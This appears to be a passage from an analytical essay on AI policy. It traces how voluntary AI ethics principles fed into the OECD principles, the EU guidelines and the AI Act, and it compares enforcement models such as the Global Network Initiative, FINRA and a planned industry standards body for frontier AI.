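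Similar wording is especially weak evidence that the earlier texts influenced the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in May 2019. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries, and its principles were the first on AI that governments agreed on together. One principle is that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". IEEE's first draft and the Asilomar principles both contain a similar phrase, "throughout their operational lifetime". But engineers had talked about product life cycles for decades, and any committee on safety might have written that sentence. A draft showing that the OECD's experts had worked from one of the earlier texts, or a statement from one of those experts saying so, would be much better evidence.

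The connection with the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, is easier to document. A group of 52 experts wrote the guidelines for the European Commission. The group included Raja Chatila, who chaired the IEEE initiative; Francesca Rossi, who had roles in all three initiatives; Jaan Tallinn of FLI; Luciano Floridi, who led AI4People; and Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now.

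In March 2018 the Commission's ethics advisers issued a statement that discussed the Partnership, Ethically Aligned Design and the Asilomar principles. The expert group built on that statement and settled on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. "Explicability", an unusual term, came from AI4People, which had drawn on all three texts.

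The European experts had clearly read and discussed the three texts, but this does not show that the guidelines would have been different without them. The experts based their principles on the fundamental rights in EU law, which are much older than the three texts, and the group's 52 members had many other sources to draw on.

The 2019 EU guidelines influenced binding law. In a recital of the 2024 AI Act, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, EU legislators cited the guidelines' seven requirements, which include human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. The articles turn some of these subjects into duties. For example, developers of high-risk systems must design them to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. This is the best support for the view that principles help to prepare laws, but the influence is strong only from the guidelines to the Act and much weaker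 in the stage before that.

### Whether principles delayed laws

The European record also counts against a simple version of Wagner's argument. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the guidelines, and companies' many published principles did not stop it from becoming law. The principles may have delayed the Act, but nobody knows when the Commission would have proposed it without them.

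The evidence that companies try to influence AI laws is stronger than the evidence that they use principles to do it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, but did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts said industry influences policy through agenda-setting, and in 13 they mentioned advocacy. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, including a reliance on self-regulation. But most did not think industry had already captured US policy, that is, turned regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense.

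Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a harsher view. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The two most common kinds were arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation" and violations or contentious readings of existing law. Their choice of events probably raised the count, because reporters write most about lobbying when legislators are about to decide something. The cases also show what companies and their allies tried, but not how much the laws changed as a result.

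A company that wants to stop a law may not need to publish principles, which are a weak way to delay regulation compared with appealing directly to political leaders. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk separately contacted President Trump to oppose a proposed industry-funded oversight body for AI. *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026) describes these contacts, citing The Wall Street Journal, and reports that Trump did not go ahead with the idea.

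Principles may matter more when legislators are undecided. The companies that made the White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. More than three years later, Congress had not passed a general AI law. The commitments may have made a law seem less urgent, but disagreement in Congress and the Trump administration's opposition to regulation are enough to explain why none passed.

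### What enforcement would add

A commitment binds a company only if someone defines what counts as keeping it, obtains evidence from inside the company, and judges that evidence independently. A breach must also carry a penalty that the company cannot escape by resigning. The Partnership's tenets do not meet the first condition, because an assessor cannot tell whether a company has "endeavoured" enough.

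The Global Network Initiative, the privacy and free-expression group that was reportedly the Partnership's model, set a stronger example. Google and Microsoft helped to found it in 2008, and Facebook joined in 2013. An outside assessor regularly examines each member company's policies and some real cases, such as its response to a government demand for a user's messages. A board drawn from companies, human-rights groups, universities and investors then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the Initiative's principles and is improving over time.

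That is a lenient test, and the public sees only a summary of the findings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation left the network in 2013 because US secrecy rules kept companies from speaking openly with other members about government surveillance. Still, the assessments give outsiders some evidence from inside the companies. The Partnership copied the network's mix of companies and civil society but has never announced assessments of this kind.

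AI companies have since considered a stronger model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). This private organisation regulates US brokerage firms and is funded mainly by their fees. The law requires firms that deal with the public to join. FINRA inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or expel them from the business. A broker it has barred cannot keep working by joining a more lenient association. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

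In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar US-led body for AI. It would vet the most advanced models before release and slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that month that the body's success would depend on how its founders designed it. The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support within the administration.

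OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to create it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, there was no public sign that it had launched.

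Its planned work is more concrete than anything in the Partnership's tenets. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's findings, lists support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting safety incidents, and a system for accrediting auditors. The body would also specify how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The planners were considering Paul Christiano, who had served on IEEE's committee on superintelligence in 2016, as a scientific adviser, although they had not yet approached everyone on their list.

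The table compares the four organisations.

| | Partnership on AI | Global Network Initiative | FINRA | Planned AI standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow its rules | Organisations that choose to join | Companies that choose to join | Brokerage firms that deal with the US public | Undecided |
| Who checks | Nobody, for the tenets | Outside assessors and a mixed board | Its own inspectors | Probably accredited auditors; possibly its own testers |
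| Cost of a breach | None described | A special review and possible loss of membership | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Undecided |
| Government's role | None | None | Requires membership and approves rules | None planned |

The companies describe FINRA as their model, but the last row shows how much of it they would leave out. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that reports of the plan described no enforcement powers. Without a law, the new body could not force a company to join or stop it from leaving. It would then be more like the Global Network Initiative, with better technical tests, than like FINRA.

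Its founders would also be writing rules for their competitors. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, warned that safety rules built around a few dominant firms could become "a cartel by any other name", especially if those firms received an exemption from competition law. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, preferred mandatory transparency, with independent tests suited to what each system can do. The concern is sound, though Cohere has an obvious interest in keeping its larger rivals from setting the rules. According to 李, the planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first evaluations, though the standards could cover those developers' models later if the models became capable enough.

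Zuckerberg argued that none of this was necessary because customers would reject AI agents that misbehaved, and companies whose systems caused harm would face legal liability. He said Meta had delayed its own agent for several months to work on security and safety. His argument is reasonable for faults that a customer can see, such as an agent booking the wrong flight. It works less well when the victim is not the customer, as when someone uses a model to attack another company's computers. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

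A private body could gain some power without a full regulator behind it. Government agencies and large customers could refuse to buy models that had not passed its audits. Legislators could protect companies that met its standards from certain lawsuits over users' misuse of their models, provided that a public agency supervised the body. Companies that leave the Partnership today lose only their membership, but leaving a body with these powers would also mean losing contracts or legal protection.
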